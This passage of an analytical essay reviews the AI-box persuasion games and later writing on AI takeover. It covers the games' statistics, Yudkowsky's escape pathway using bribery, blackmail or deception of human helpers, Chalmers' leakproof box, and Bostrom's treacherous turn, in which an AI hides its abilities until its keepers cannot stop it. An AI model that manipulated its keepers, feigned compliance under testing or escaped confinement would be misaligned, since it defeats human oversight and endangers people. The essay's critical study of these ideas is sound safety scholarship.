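| March 2002 | Yudkowsky and Nathan Russell | Yudkowsky pays $10 for a refusal | Secrecy, two-hour minimum | Release |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky and David McFadzean | Yudkowsky pays $20 for a refusal | Secrecy, two-hour minimum; about 4 hours | Release |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky and Carl Shulman | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars for a release | Details secret | Release |
| By 2008 (two games) | Yudkowsky and two gatekeepers, one of them Russell Wallace | Gatekeeper pays thousands of dollars for a release | Details secret | No release in either |
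| 2000s (26 games) | Justin Corwin and people he approached | Unknown | No time limit | Release in many, not all |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage and MixedNuts | Unknown | About 6 hours | No release |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider and Tuxedage | None reported | Yudkowsky's rules; 1 hour 20 minutes | AI player conceded |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage and SoundLogic | Gatekeeper pays $20 to play, $40 for a release | Tuxedage's rules; about 2 hours | Release |
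| September 2013 | Tuxedage and Alexei | Gatekeeper pays $300 to play, $750 for a release | Tuxedage's rules, but the gatekeeper decides the facts; 2 hours 30 minutes | No release |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage and an anonymous gatekeeper | Gatekeeper pays $300 to play, $750 for a release | Tuxedage's rules; 5 hours | No release |
| 2015 | pinkgothic and Tarwedge | None reported | Tuxedage's rules; 2 hours 32 minutes | Release |
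| After September 2013 | Unnamed player and an anonymous gatekeeper | None reported | Yudkowsky's rules; 2 hours 20 minutes | No release |
| 2024 | Ra and Datawitch | None | Yudkowsky's rules, slightly changed; about 4 hours | Release |

### How much the numbers can bear

The AI player got out in six of the thirteen games outside Corwin's series, but these games don't support the conclusion that a good human persuader wins about half the time.

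Yudkowsky won three of his five games, or 60 percent, but five games are too few to estimate his success rate precisely. Even if his opponents were a fair sample of some larger group and each game had the same chance of ending in a release, the 95 percent confidence interval for that chance would run from roughly 15 to 95 percent. At a true rate of 15 percent, he would win three or more games in five about one time in forty, and at 95 percent he would win three or fewer about as often. The results are therefore consistent with both a persuader who usually fails and one who almost always succeeds.

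The assumptions are too generous anyway, because the gatekeepers volunteered. Almost all those whose backgrounds are known came from a small community that enjoys arguing about AI, and several paid to take part. Someone who pays $300 for a game probably wants an experience as well as a win. Alexei said his game was well worth the money even though he had kept the AI in. Tuxedage wondered whether such praise came partly from people wanting to feel they had spent their money well.

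Reporting is also uneven, because a release makes a better story than a gatekeeper saying no for two hours. Under Datawitch's account, one commenter suggested publication bias and mentioned having "predictably" won as gatekeeper without reporting it. Another recalled easily beating a friend in about 2015. A commenter on the bureaucratic game claimed never to have lost as gatekeeper, and SoundLogic had also won earlier games. Yudkowsky's own page about the experiment lists only the two games of 2002, both wins. It omits his defeats, which he reported in 2008.

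Nobody knows how many games went unreported, but we can estimate how many it would take to make the reported releases unsurprising. Five gatekeepers stated their chance of losing before they played. SoundLogic first guessed 1 percent, then 10 after hearing about Tuxedage's previous games. Alexei guessed 2 percent, the anonymous gatekeeper less than 1, and Tarwedge zero, while Datawitch thought losing impossible. Three of the five opened the box. If each had really had a 10 percent chance of doing so, three or more releases would happen less than 1 percent of the time. For three releases to be unremarkable at that rate, people would have to have played about thirty such games and left about twenty-five gatekeeper wins unreported. That many games is believable, but the roughly three hundred needed at a 1 percent rate are not.

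The games support Yudkowsky's modest starting claim that people who can't imagine what would persuade them are poor judges of whether something will. Alexei, who won, drew the same lesson and called his own failure to think of a persuasive argument "a terrible method" for estimating the odds.

### Money, loyalty and publicity

In five of the thirteen games, the gatekeeper stood to lose at least $750 by opening the box. Only Shulman opened it, having decided in advance not to care about the money. In the other eight games, where the stakes were small, absent or unknown, five gatekeepers opened it. This fits Shulman's view that a real outside motive is enough to win, but the support is weak. If the six releases had been spread at random among the thirteen games, the five high-stakes games would have had one or none about 18 percent of the time. Alexei also had a friendlier rule, and the anonymous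 gatekeeper could draw on Tuxedage's earlier reports.

One commenter on Datawitch's account offered to play gatekeeper and stake between $10,000 and $100,000 against a tenth as much from the AI player. At those odds, an AI player would profit on average if their chance of getting out was better than one in eleven. The commenter predicted that nobody would accept and suspected that previous gatekeepers hadn't cared enough about keeping the AI in.

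With a $100,000 bet, the gatekeeper loses more by opening the box but has no more reason to open it. A game played for that stake is better evidence of whether a person can talk a stranger out of a large sum than of whether a gatekeeper would refuse an AI's offer of a cure for cancer.

RationalWiki's entry says that Yudkowsky beat his "acolytes" and lost to outsiders. "Acolytes" is unfair to Russell and McFadzean, who were disputing his claim when they agreed to play. But they shared his expectation that machines would become superintelligent and that the good ones might transform human life. An imaginary AI's promises can tempt a gatekeeper who believes this, but not one who thinks the whole subject is nonsense. The later gatekeepers were closer still to Yudkowsky's views, and their games couldn't convert them to the AI-box argument because they already believed it. Before playing, Alexei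 gave a real AI a 99 percent chance of beating him, and Datawitch expected to have no chance against one.

Shared beliefs also raise the most awkward suspicion about the releases, which is that some gatekeepers gave in, or said they had, because a release would make people worry more about AI. Shulman thought Yudkowsky's defeats made collusion unlikely, since somebody who had faked his earlier wins would hardly have gone on to play for thousands of dollars and lose. This is a good argument against the games having been staged, but it doesn't rule out a gatekeeper who honestly tried to win and was then persuaded that a release would be useful publicity. A worried person might well give up $20 for that reason but not $5,000, so if the publicity argument had worked, we would expect Yudkowsky to win at low stakes and lose at high ones, as he did.

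Datawitch's game offers little support for the suspicion that players gave in for the sake of the cause. Datawitch wrote afterwards that the account wasn't really meant to persuade people that boxing fails, and that Datawitch wouldn't have played if that had been the aim. SoundLogic's regret about his game would be strange if he had given in for the cause. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone did so in the 2002 games.

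### What secrecy costs

On another forum, in *The AI Box Experiment*, Byzantine Laser wanted to know which tactics had worked, because a list of them would help people plan a defence. A scientist in the discussion asked why anyone should believe the games had happened, since one person with two accounts could be playing both the AI and the gatekeeper. A member called Arenamontanus knew some of the people involved and found them sincere, but thought someone ought to run the experiment properly and publish it, without the secrecy. He supposed nobody had because the people who cared had already convinced themselves and saw better uses for their time.

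As a compromise, Tuxedage let a previous opponent read each disputed log. MixedNuts confirmed that the SoundLogic game had followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous one. This makes it less likely that the games were made up, but the readers came from the same small circle and did not vouch for the gatekeeper's motives. A commenter on Datawitch's account suggested that a trusted outsider could read the log and publicly answer a few questions, including whether the gatekeeper had yielded to draw attention to AI safety. That would address the main suspicion while keeping the conversation private.

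Datawitch and Ra kept their log secret for privacy. Datawitch would have left some things unsaid if expecting an audience. Another commenter noted that publication would also give the gatekeeper a strong reason to refuse to let the AI out, to avoid becoming known as the person who fell for it. Playing with a public log may therefore change the game and perhaps make it easier for the gatekeeper.

Yudkowsky predicted in 2002 that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have worked on them. When pinkgothic published one, the first reader to comment said almost exactly that, but added that it showed "very convincingly" what would happen with a real boxed AI, because somebody would let it out. Another reader still couldn't believe the result, but accepted that this game, unlike the secret ones, seemed to be real. So Yudkowsky was right about the reaction, but he seems to have underestimated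 how much publishing a log would help persuade people that a release took place.

Secrecy also keeps gatekeepers from learning how earlier ones lost. The anonymous gatekeeper credited Tuxedage's published hints with preventing a release, and Tuxedage agreed that revealing them had hurt his chances. If they are right, such knowledge helps gatekeepers win. People who expect to guard a real AI would want it, even if no list of human tactics could cover everything a superintelligence might try.

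### The AI player's handicaps

Defenders of the games answer most of these doubts by pointing out that the AI player lacks advantages a real AI would have. Datawitch granted that the stakes in the game were lower but argued that the gatekeeper's task was also much easier. A gatekeeper in the game has to hold out for two hours, while a real one might face the AI for eight hours every working day. A real AI might also copy itself to another computer without anyone's permission. Some AI players get out even without these advantages, which seemed to Datawitch to be at least weak evidence that a superintelligence would too.

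"Weak" is about right. The human player is the weaker persuader, but often knows the target better than a sealed machine could. Tuxedage researched SoundLogic, Ra lived with Datawitch, and pinkgothic had years of shared role-play to draw on. Datawitch answered that an AI with access to someone's private chats would know just as much. That may well be true of a machine with broad access to outside information, but giving a boxed AI that access would weaken its confinement. Experiments since 2022 have measured how persuasive actual AI systems are, so they don't need a human stand-in.

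### Why prisoners rarely talk their way out

Prisons look like a much larger trial of the same idea. Some prisoners are cleverer than their guards, yet guards hardly ever let one go because of something he said. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, an essay from 2023, makes the comparison by imagining Yudkowsky in a cell. He can talk himself out of an imaginary box about half the time, but the essay expresses strong doubt that he could persuade a prison guard to free him in a few hours. It concludes that AI safety researchers make bad gatekeepers because they are "unusually willing to change their mind in response to an argument", and that better candidates would hold a simple morality without reflecting on it much, or be trained not to budge, like guards and spies.

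A reader objected that a prisoner has very little to offer a guard. The guard who lets him out will almost certainly be caught, and the prisoner then has to hide for the rest of his life. A superintelligence might offer far more and be able to deliver it. Another reader answered that someone who released a dangerous AI could also expect to be arrested and attacked in the press. The game leaves out such penalties because the AI player can declare that there won't be any.

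Arenamontanus had heard the comparison from a colleague and explained it differently. A prisoner has to get past a system that punishes disloyal guards and checks their decisions, which can be much harder than convincing one person. Byzantine Laser added that a guard who wants to help must still get the prisoner past a colleague at the front door, which makes the guard less likely to try. The equivalent for an AI would be to have its outside connections controlled by people who hardly ever talk to it. A third member pointed out that psychologists regularly talk to prisoners without having the keys. Arenamontanus thought this wouldn't be enough, since people might free an AI by running a program it had written or following its innocent-looking advice. He suggested sending its answers to someone other than the person who asks the questions.

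Unlike a prison guard, the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game has to decide whether the prisoner should be released. The programmers in the original proposal mean to hold the AI only until they are convinced that it is safe. A forum member called King Shere compared them to a parole board, and unreformed criminals do sometimes convince parole boards. The staff of an AI company who read a model's output and decide whether to release it are in a similar position. One commenter on Datawitch's account thought that many of these staff were too sure that they could resist persuasion.

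The low rate of escapes by persuasion is therefore good evidence that institutions can hold persuasive people, as long as nobody has to reconsider their sentences. It is weaker evidence that a box will hold an AI if its keepers expect to open it some day. None of the games tested a real institution, although one gatekeeper wore his opponent out by imitating a bureaucracy.

### A small chance, many times over

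An AI box has to hold in every conversation. In a discussion with Shulman about Yudkowsky's defeats, another LessWrong member argued that even a 1 percent chance of the AI talking its way out would be a disaster, because no other precaution helps if the AI can persuade someone to switch that precaution off. On this view, it hardly matters that people playing the AI lose more than half of their games.

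Suppose that each conversation has a 1 percent chance of ending in a release, regardless of how the others turn out. The chance of a hundred conversations without a release is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the chance of at least one release is about 63 percent. An AI that has ten conversations a day with its keepers would reach that figure in ten days.

The conversations are probably not independent, and assuming that they are could make the estimate too high or too low. The 1 percent might mean that one keeper in a hundred would give in to the AI and the rest never would. A hundred conversations with the same keeper would then still carry a risk of 1 percent, while a hundred with different keepers would again carry a risk of 63 percent. Rotating keepers would therefore increase the risk if any one of them could release the AI. The risk could also rise with each conversation if the AI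 remembers its failures and improves, or if the keeper grows tired or attached to it. But keepers can learn too, and they might end the series early by shutting the AI down after its first serious attempt.

Requiring two people to agree to release the AI would make its release much less likely if their decisions were independent. If each had a 1 percent chance of giving in, the chance that both did would be 0.01 percent per conversation and about 1 percent over a hundred conversations. But if the same words would persuade both, requiring the second person's agreement would not reduce the risk.

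In Shulman's discussion, one member replied that the AI might not try to escape. A prisoner who faces execution for a failed escape may not gamble on a 1 percent chance, and builders might design an AI that wouldn't either. The other member pointed out that people flee North Korean prison camps at about those odds because they are desperate and have no better option. The first proposed making staying in the box a fairly good option for the AI.

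## 2006 to 2018: from the box to the takeover story

An AI-box game ends when the gatekeeper opens the box, so the players never have to explain what the AI would do next. A program that has just obtained an internet connection is still far from controlling the world. Yudkowsky tried to describe how it could get from one to the other in a chapter he drafted in 2006. That June, he announced it by email as the "new standard introductory material on Friendly AI", to replace a book-length text from his institute. In the August draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that he knew of "no existing major works to cite" and had analysed the matter from his own perspective. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) published the chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection they edited for Oxford University Press. Its publication gave scholars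 a source they could cite for an argument from the mailing lists.

### From a connection to physical power

Much of the chapter is about other things, such as how people misjudge intelligence. The takeover argument in it runs roughly like this:

1. An AI could become far more intelligent than people, perhaps very suddenly.
2. It could also think about a million times faster than they do.
3. With an internet connection and a little unwitting human help, it could build fast machinery of its own.
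4. Once it had that machinery, people couldn't react in time to stop it.
5. Unless its builders had got its goals right, it would have no reason to spare them.

Yudkowsky compared the sudden jump in intelligence to the first nuclear reactor. In the pile that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942, each fission set off 1.0006 further fissions on average, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died out. Similarly, if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,700, before the process stops. If each leads to 1.0006 more, the number of improvements keeps growing.

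The analogy explains how steady progress could have a sudden effect. But Fermi could hold his pile at a multiplication factor of 1.0006, whereas an AI might find each improvement harder than the last, and the explosion would end once each improvement led, on average, to fewer than one more. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't calculate any of this. He thought that sharp jumps were likely and that a careful designer should assume they would happen. Assuming a jump is good engineering advice, but it doesn't make one more probable.

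Yudkowsky argued that the laws of physics would allow a brain a million times faster than a human one, which is the speed of Vinge's prisoner. The fastest neurons fire only about 1,000 times a second, and their signals travel at about half a millionth of the speed of light. An obvious objection is that a mind this fast couldn't do much if it depended on much slower humans to act for it.

Yudkowsky answered by asking what a human civilisation would do if it were locked in a box and could act on the outside world only through "the glacially slow movement of alien tentacles". He said it would put all its ingenuity into finding the shortest route to faster tools. The box here represents the slowness of the outside world rather than deliberate confinement, since the AI in this chapter has email from the start.

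Yudkowsky then described "one imaginable fast pathway". The AI solves an open scientific problem by thought alone and buys services that commercial laboratories sell online. It uses payment, blackmail or deception to get at least one person to do some simple physical work. This produces crude molecular machinery, which the AI uses to build better machinery. He imagined this taking about a week after the AI solved the scientific problem. An AI thinking a million times faster than a human would experience that week as more than 19,000 years.

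The human helper in this pathway has a much smaller part than the gatekeeper in the game. A gatekeeper knows what is at stake and has to decide to release the AI anyway, while the helper needn't know that an AI is involved. The AI can approach anyone on the internet and try somebody else after a refusal. This is closer to ordinary fraud, which criminals manage every day, so the step would still be plausible even if every gatekeeper had refused to release the AI. Yudkowsky didn't mention the games when he described the pathway.

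The science is harder to accept, because the AI's designs have to work after very few trials. Each trial takes days of outside time, however fast the AI thinks. An AI that spent 19,000 years on theory and ran three experiments might end up with a great many untested ideas. Yudkowsky's general answer was that an AI whose path is blocked will choose another, as a hacker combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer. But most of the alternatives he listed also involve making something new that works in the physical world.

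If the AI gets its fast machinery, events happen on its timescale, and by the time a person realizes that something must be done, it is too late. The scenario involves no war or robot army. Yudkowsky thought that fiction had misled people about this, because a good story needs an enemy strong enough to be frightening but weak enough to lose in the end.

None of this gives the AI a reason to act. Yudkowsky used the name Giant Cheesecake Fallacy for the mistake of assuming that an AI will do something just because it can. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He expected trouble for a different reason, which was that builders might give an AI goals they didn't intend. His example was a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard for machines that would learn to recognise human happiness in faces,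 voices and gestures and value it above everything else. While such a machine was weak, it could get smiles only by helping people, but with enough power it might cover the galaxy in tiny pictures of smiling faces. It wouldn't hate anyone, but, in Yudkowsky's words, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky's analogy from image recognition didn't apply to machines that learn from rewards in general. In Hibbard's model, people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. This is an improvement on training the machine only once, but it stops helping if the machine becomes able to produce those expressions without actual agreement.

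Yudkowsky warned that every detail added to a story like his pathway makes it less probable, though people often judge the more detailed story to be likelier. After listing ways in which the AI might do better than his plan, he wrote, "I do not know. I am not that smart." He also sorted the usual ways of imagining a superintelligence into three families and called all three unreliable. People compare it to a human genius, to a civilisation from a later century, or to a different species that stands to us as a human with a gun stands to a wolf. He thought the species comparison was probably the most accurate, but that it "does not lend itself to making up detailed stories", so he told his story in terms of future technology instead.

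His story is meant to work like a win in the AI-box game. The argument is that if one person has thought of a way, a much better mind would find one at least as good. But the story is weaker evidence than the games that a way exists, because somebody did open the box in those games, whereas nobody has ever carried out the pathway he describes.

### Humanity in the box

In May 2008 Yudkowsky published *That Alien Message*, a story that puts humanity in the AI's position. The average IQ is 140 on our scale, and one person in a thousand is an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After about six weeks people have received 4.2 million bits, and in time they work out that the bits form a picture of a scene in a universe with different physics. Another picture arrives ten years later, then a third, and by then physicists have a fair idea of how things move there.

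Over the following millennia, people watch tentacled creatures try to teach them the word "rock". They become reasonably sure that their world is a simulation on the creatures' computer and that the creatures aren't very intelligent. They hide their own intelligence, study alien psychology and persuade the aliens to give them internet access. They then follow nearly the same route as the AI in the chapter, including the use of an unsuspecting helper, and the aliens never notice.

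The story spans three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster. The ten years between pictures last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens. The half hour in which the humans learn alien psychology and persuade the aliens to give them internet access lasts about three and a half million years for the humans, who can use that time to prepare their moves.

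Yudkowsky had argued from physics for a millionfold speedup, but not for the story's 60 billion. At the lower figure, three days outside would be about 8,200 years inside, and half an hour would be 57 years. That is still plenty of time to plan a conversation, but it is much less clear that it is enough to work out an alien physics, biology and mind from scratch. This looks easy in the story partly because the story allows 60,000 times as long.

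The other premise is that a good enough mind can learn a great deal from very little data. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. If this premise is true, a sealed AI could learn enough about people to argue with them, which Colin Hales had doubted in 2002.

Yudkowsky granted that there is a limit, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But the limit is high, because thirty bits could single out one possibility in a billion, and the first picture in the story contains 4.2 million. He argued that people who hear "there is a limit" assume that it lies near what humans can do.

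Yudkowsky is right about that, but his limit describes a reasoner that checks every computable hypothesis, which would take infinite computing power. A real mind runs out of computing power long before it has learned everything it could from its data. He was inclined to say that even a superintelligence would not come close to the limit, though he didn't trust himself to set bounds on one.

Yudkowsky also noted that bits carry no information about things they aren't correlated with. Three webcam frames of a falling apple contain a lot of information about falling but very little about what the webcam's owner wants or fears, which an AI would need to know to get out. Many different kinds of mind could have built the same camera. Even the people in the story need more than physics to understand the aliens' psychology. They guess at it from evolution and long observation, and then talk to the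 aliens. An AI's keepers would be harder to read if they revealed less about themselves, but training it on human writing already reveals almost everything about them.

Because the prisoners are human, the reader also takes for granted three things about them, any of which might not be true of an AI. They had a whole world in which to develop mathematics and physics before the first picture arrived. They stick to one plan for half a billion years. And they have an obvious reason to want to escape, since careless creatures run the computer they live on.

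The chapter, published the same year, opens with a long warning against predicting a nonhuman mind by imagining oneself in its place. Yudkowsky cited an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil, who gave people stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. When the subjects retold the stories or answered questions about them, they still tended to treat Uncomp as having humanlike limits. *That Alien Message* corrects this mistake about ability but encourages readers to assume that a nonhuman mind has humanlike motives.

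It is also part of the set-up that no alien suspects anything or checks what the prisoners are doing online. Anyone who builds a superintelligence today has at least had the chance to read the story or watch Rational Animations' YouTube adaptation, *That Alien Message* (2024).

### A box that leaks nothing

The philosopher David Chalmers brought the AI box into academic philosophy. *The leakproof singularity* (2009) describes a talk in which he proposed creating AI inside a simulated world with no way out and no input from our world. Its makers would go slowly. His phrase "no red pills" refers to *The Matrix*, in which a red pill lets people leave the simulation. Anna Salamon of Yudkowsky's institute had opened that day's programme with a talk on the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

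In the article that followed, *The singularity* (2010), Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof box is impossible "or at least pointless". People build the AI because they want something from it, even if only to see what it does. As soon as they look, information leaves the box and begins to affect them, and they also control whether the AI gets out.

An AI that can talk to its keepers can tell them about the diseases it would cure. Chalmers thought a superintelligence could go further by working out human psychology and choosing the messages most likely to get it released. If it can't talk but has read human writing, it can still behave in whatever way will persuade the people watching to let it out. The builders therefore have to stop information about humans from leaking in as well. But the quirks of the simulated world they designed may still reveal something about them.

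An AI that understood it was being tested could behave well until the test was over. This is a stronger argument than the one the games were meant to support, because the AI doesn't need to talk to its keepers. Neither the sledgehammer Yudkowsky imagined in 1999 nor a rule against talking to the AI would help keepers who were drawing the wrong conclusions from what they saw.

The first half of the argument is close to a proof, since an AI that affects nobody is useless. The second half is weaker, because the information that gets out may not be enough, or of the right kind, to make a keeper open the box. Chalmers wrote that a superintelligence that can communicate with us and wants to leave will leave. This assumes that some message would get it out, which the doubters on the mailing lists had questioned.

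He did, however, expect the method to work for at least a while on early, weaker AIs, and he thought it was almost certainly safer than giving them bodies in our world.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci was unimpressed by the discussion. In a reply published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he wrote that he had thought the easiest solution was "to simply unplug the machines". That would work well if the AI had alarmed its keepers enough for them to want to do it. It would be of little use in the situation Chalmers worried about, where the keepers see no reason to unplug the AI or have been promised a cure for something.

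Other academics took the article up in numbers, and Chalmers later wrote a reply to a symposium of 26 commentaries on it.

### The escape becomes one phase of four

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom gave the box its most careful academic treatment in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). Their subject was the oracle AI, a name that Bostrom was the first to suggest, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. They discussed the oracle's ability to manipulate people alongside other problems, such as which questions are safe to ask it and how to measure its accuracy. They concluded that an oracle "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous". On this view, a box may be useful, but a builder shouldn't rely on it.

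Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the takeover story to many more readers. Bostrom divided it into four phases. In the first, programmers build an AI that still depends on them to improve it. In the second, it becomes better than they are at designing AI, improves itself rapidly and acquires other abilities, including manipulating people and hacking. In the third, it plans in secret, hides its abilities and pretends to be docile while it gathers money, computing power and human helpers. In the fourth, it no longer needs secrecy and acts openly. It might kill everyone in a single strike, or people might die because it uses their habitat for something else.

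In Bostrom's story, the box appears in the third phase, and only as a possibility. If the builders have confined the AI, it persuades its gatekeepers to give it a connection or hacks its way out. The story could still happen even if the AI-box argument were false, because the AI could exploit a software bug or might never have been boxed. The gatekeeper is also worse off than in earlier versions, since the AI is already superintelligent when they meet.

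Bostrom reprinted Yudkowsky's pathway as an illustration. Like Yudkowsky, he told readers not to dwell on the details, because a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human could. It is consistent to offer a concrete story and ask readers not to judge the argument by it, but this makes the argument hard to criticise. If a critic finds a flaw in one route, a defender can reply that the AI would take another, which the critic can't examine because nobody has described it.

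Yudkowsky's AI takes over before anyone can respond, while Bostrom's has to avoid discovery while it prepares, so it needs less speed but much more deception. Bostrom argued that we should expect deception, because an AI that wants something its keepers would object to has good reason to cooperate while it is weak and to stop cooperating once they can no longer prevent it from getting what it wants. He called the moment when the deception ends the "treacherous turn".

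This undermines the plan to keep the AI boxed until it has proved safe, because watching it can convince the keepers only if a dangerous AI would behave differently. Suppose they think the AI is equally likely to be safe or treacherous, and that a safe AI would pass their tests 99 percent of the time and a treacherous one 95 percent. After it passes, they should be about 51 percent confident that it is safe, however secure the box is.

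The treacherous turn requires an AI that is good at deception by the time it first has something to hide. An AI that began scheming before it was good at deception would probably make mistakes, and its keepers would learn from them what to look for. But the keepers would have to take the mistakes seriously, and not just train the AI until they stopped seeing any.

### How the games became a citation

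The games entered the academic literature along with the argument. In a 2010 footnote, Chalmers referred readers to "some experiments in 'AI-boxing'" in which people playing the AI "attempt to convince" others to let them out. He didn't report who had won, but this doesn't weaken his case for leakage, which doesn't depend on the games.

*Thinking inside the box* cites Yudkowsky's web page about the experiment, and its acknowledgements thank him and Carl Shulman, one of the gatekeepers who had let him out. This was not improper, and in such a small field it was probably unavoidable. But a citation in a respectable journal can suggest that outsiders had examined the games and found them sound, when the people citing them were from the same circle as the players. In 2013 Armstrong went further and cited Yudkowsky's wins as proof.

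*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) is about testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas. It reports that "in an experiment" Yudkowsky had convinced people playing the gatekeeper to let him out "despite a monetary incentive not to do so", and that "this result was replicated by others". From this it concludes that nobody should let an untrusted AGI above some level of intelligence hold two-way conversations.

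Each statement is defensible on its own. There was a monetary incentive, but it was tiny in the two games of 2002. Yudkowsky lost most of the later games, which were played for thousands of dollars, and Babcock and colleagues don't mention them. Other people have also got out, so the result has been repeated if it is only that a human can sometimes do it. In most sciences, though, "replicated" means that someone followed the same procedure and got much the same outcome. Tuxedage changed the rules, and got out once in four games as the AI.

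Yudkowsky had claimed only "strictly anecdotal evidence". By 2016 his anecdote was being described as a replicated experiment, although the only new data since 2002 were more anecdotes, including several defeats. He is partly responsible for this, because he named the game an experiment and his page about it leaves out his defeats.

Babcock and colleagues used the games to argue against chatting with an untrusted superintelligence. Their advice doesn't depend much on the word "replicated", because they also cited separate work on how easily people can be manipulated, and the advice would be sensible even if gatekeepers gave in only one time in fifty. The exaggeration matters more to a reader who wants to know how likely a release is, because "replicated" suggests that it happens reliably.

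By 2018 the claim had reached astronomy. In *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, Hippke and Learned (2018) asked what people should do with a message from space that contains an AI. They imagined running it on a computer in a box on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs in place. Even so, they wrote that "current research indicates that even well-designed boxes are useless", because a clever enough AI would talk or trick its guards into letting it go.

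They cited two sources for this, a 2016 volume on security for the Internet of Things and the 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box*, which had found that a confined oracle might be safer than an unconfined AI. They didn't mention the games. "Useless" is a much stronger claim than the 2012 paper's finding. The phrase "current research" also suggests measurements, but that paper analyses and criticises proposals. A reader who searched its references for a test of persuasion would find Yudkowsky's page and its two text chats.

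Hippke and Learned added their own arguments, some of which are better than the citation. The AI might offer a guard a cure for his dying daughter. News of its promises might leak out, a cult might form around it, and a democratic government might end up confining the AI against the wishes of most voters. They at least look beyond the lone gatekeeper to the political pressure a real box would face.

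They also argued that if the AI has any chance of escaping in each period, it will get out eventually. That is true if the chance stays the same, but not if it falls fast enough. If the risk is 1 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent. The keepers could also end the experiment, presumably by using the fusion bombs.

Hippke and Learned warn in their abstract that people who want to avoid all risk would have to destroy any complex message. In their conclusion, however, they judge the danger very small and the possible benefit very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read such a message.

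## 2007 to 2017: the objection that one person imagined it

A takeover scenario's author decides everything that happens in it. In the pathway he sketched in 2006, Yudkowsky decided that the AI would solve its scientific problem by thought alone, that the laboratories would fill its orders without asking why, that the hired helper would follow instructions, and that the resulting machinery would work. He could just as easily have written that customs held the parcel for a month and the first batch was unusable, and then the AI would have lost. The ending depends on the author's assumptions, and a reader who finds it convincing may simply share them.

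Even the AI-box game is a better test than a scenario that one person imagined, because a second person plays the gatekeeper and can refuse to let the AI out. Armies that rehearse a battle have a separate officer play the enemy for the same reason.

A convincing story is weak evidence if a good writer could have produced it whether or not it was true. Suppose a writer could come up with a convincing takeover story nine times in ten if takeover were feasible, and eight times in ten if it weren't. A reader who started at even odds should, after reading such a story, put the probability that takeover is feasible at about 53 percent. The story has to count slightly in favour of the idea, because it would have counted against the idea if clever people had tried for years to write a coherent takeover story and had all failed.

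### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected to arguments that start with a technology somebody might develop and end with a consequence that demands attention now. In such arguments, he wrote, "an imagined future overwhelms the present". He was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, not AI takeover. One of his examples begins with the reasonable thought that if we could conquer ageing, withholding the cure might amount to murder. The argument then drops the "if" and concludes that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is an accomplice to murder.

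The AI-box argument is also a conditional: if somebody builds a superintelligence and seals it in a computer, it will talk its way out. People make the mistake Nordmann described when they treat the escape as fact and stop asking how likely it is that anyone will build such a system and seal it in.

Nordmann also separated what is physically possible, meaning anything that doesn't contradict the laws of nature, from what is technically possible, meaning anything people can build. Yudkowsky's case for a mind a million times faster than ours rests on the speed of light and the firing rate of neurons, so it shows only that such a mind is physically possible. An advanced AI might build things that people can't, but people have to build the first advanced AI, and that AI has to start with the tools people have.

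One of Nordmann's targets was a passage in which Nick Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so people should consider the possibility of having it by then. Nordmann accused him of sliding from "we can't be certain" to "it's as likely as not". That is a bit harsh, since Bostrom was asking readers to consider it. The example was also unlucky, because AI has since advanced so quickly that Bostrom's date now looks cautious.

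Nordmann also worried that ethical concern is scarce and that people waste it on remote futures. He contrasted this with global warming, where people first convinced themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. But the attention a danger deserves depends on its size as well as its likelihood. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, which is enough to justify having some philosophers study it. However, this calculation requires an estimate of the probability, and a story can't be the basis for that estimate.

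Nordmann wanted people to stop asking what the future will bring and to ask why they should accept a particular promise about it. Yudkowsky met that standard fairly well in 2002, when he questioned other people's promise to keep an AI in sealed hardware until it was safe. Nordmann's criticism applies more to Yudkowsky's takeover stories, because there he is the one describing a future technology and what it will do.

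### Hanson asks for tested ideas

Robin Hanson, the economist who had published the 1998 singularity posts, argued with Yudkowsky for several weeks in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. They later collected the posts in a book. Hanson often speculated about the far future himself, but he objected that Yudkowsky was asking readers to believe "your own new unvetted theories and abstractions". Hanson preferred to borrow ideas from fields such as growth theory, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking ideas against each other and against data.

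Yudkowsky thought he needed new ideas because the subject was so far from anything existing fields had studied. Hanson answered with the rule "test near, apply far". He argued that an idea about superintelligence should also have consequences for things people can already observe, and that they should test it on those things first. If it passed, they would have some reason to trust it when applied to superintelligence.

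Hanson drew his own comparison from economic history. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. The first change made growth nearly 280 times faster, and the second made it 60 times faster. Hanson was therefore predicting major change himself, since another jump of similar size would produce an economy that doubles between every three weeks and every three months.

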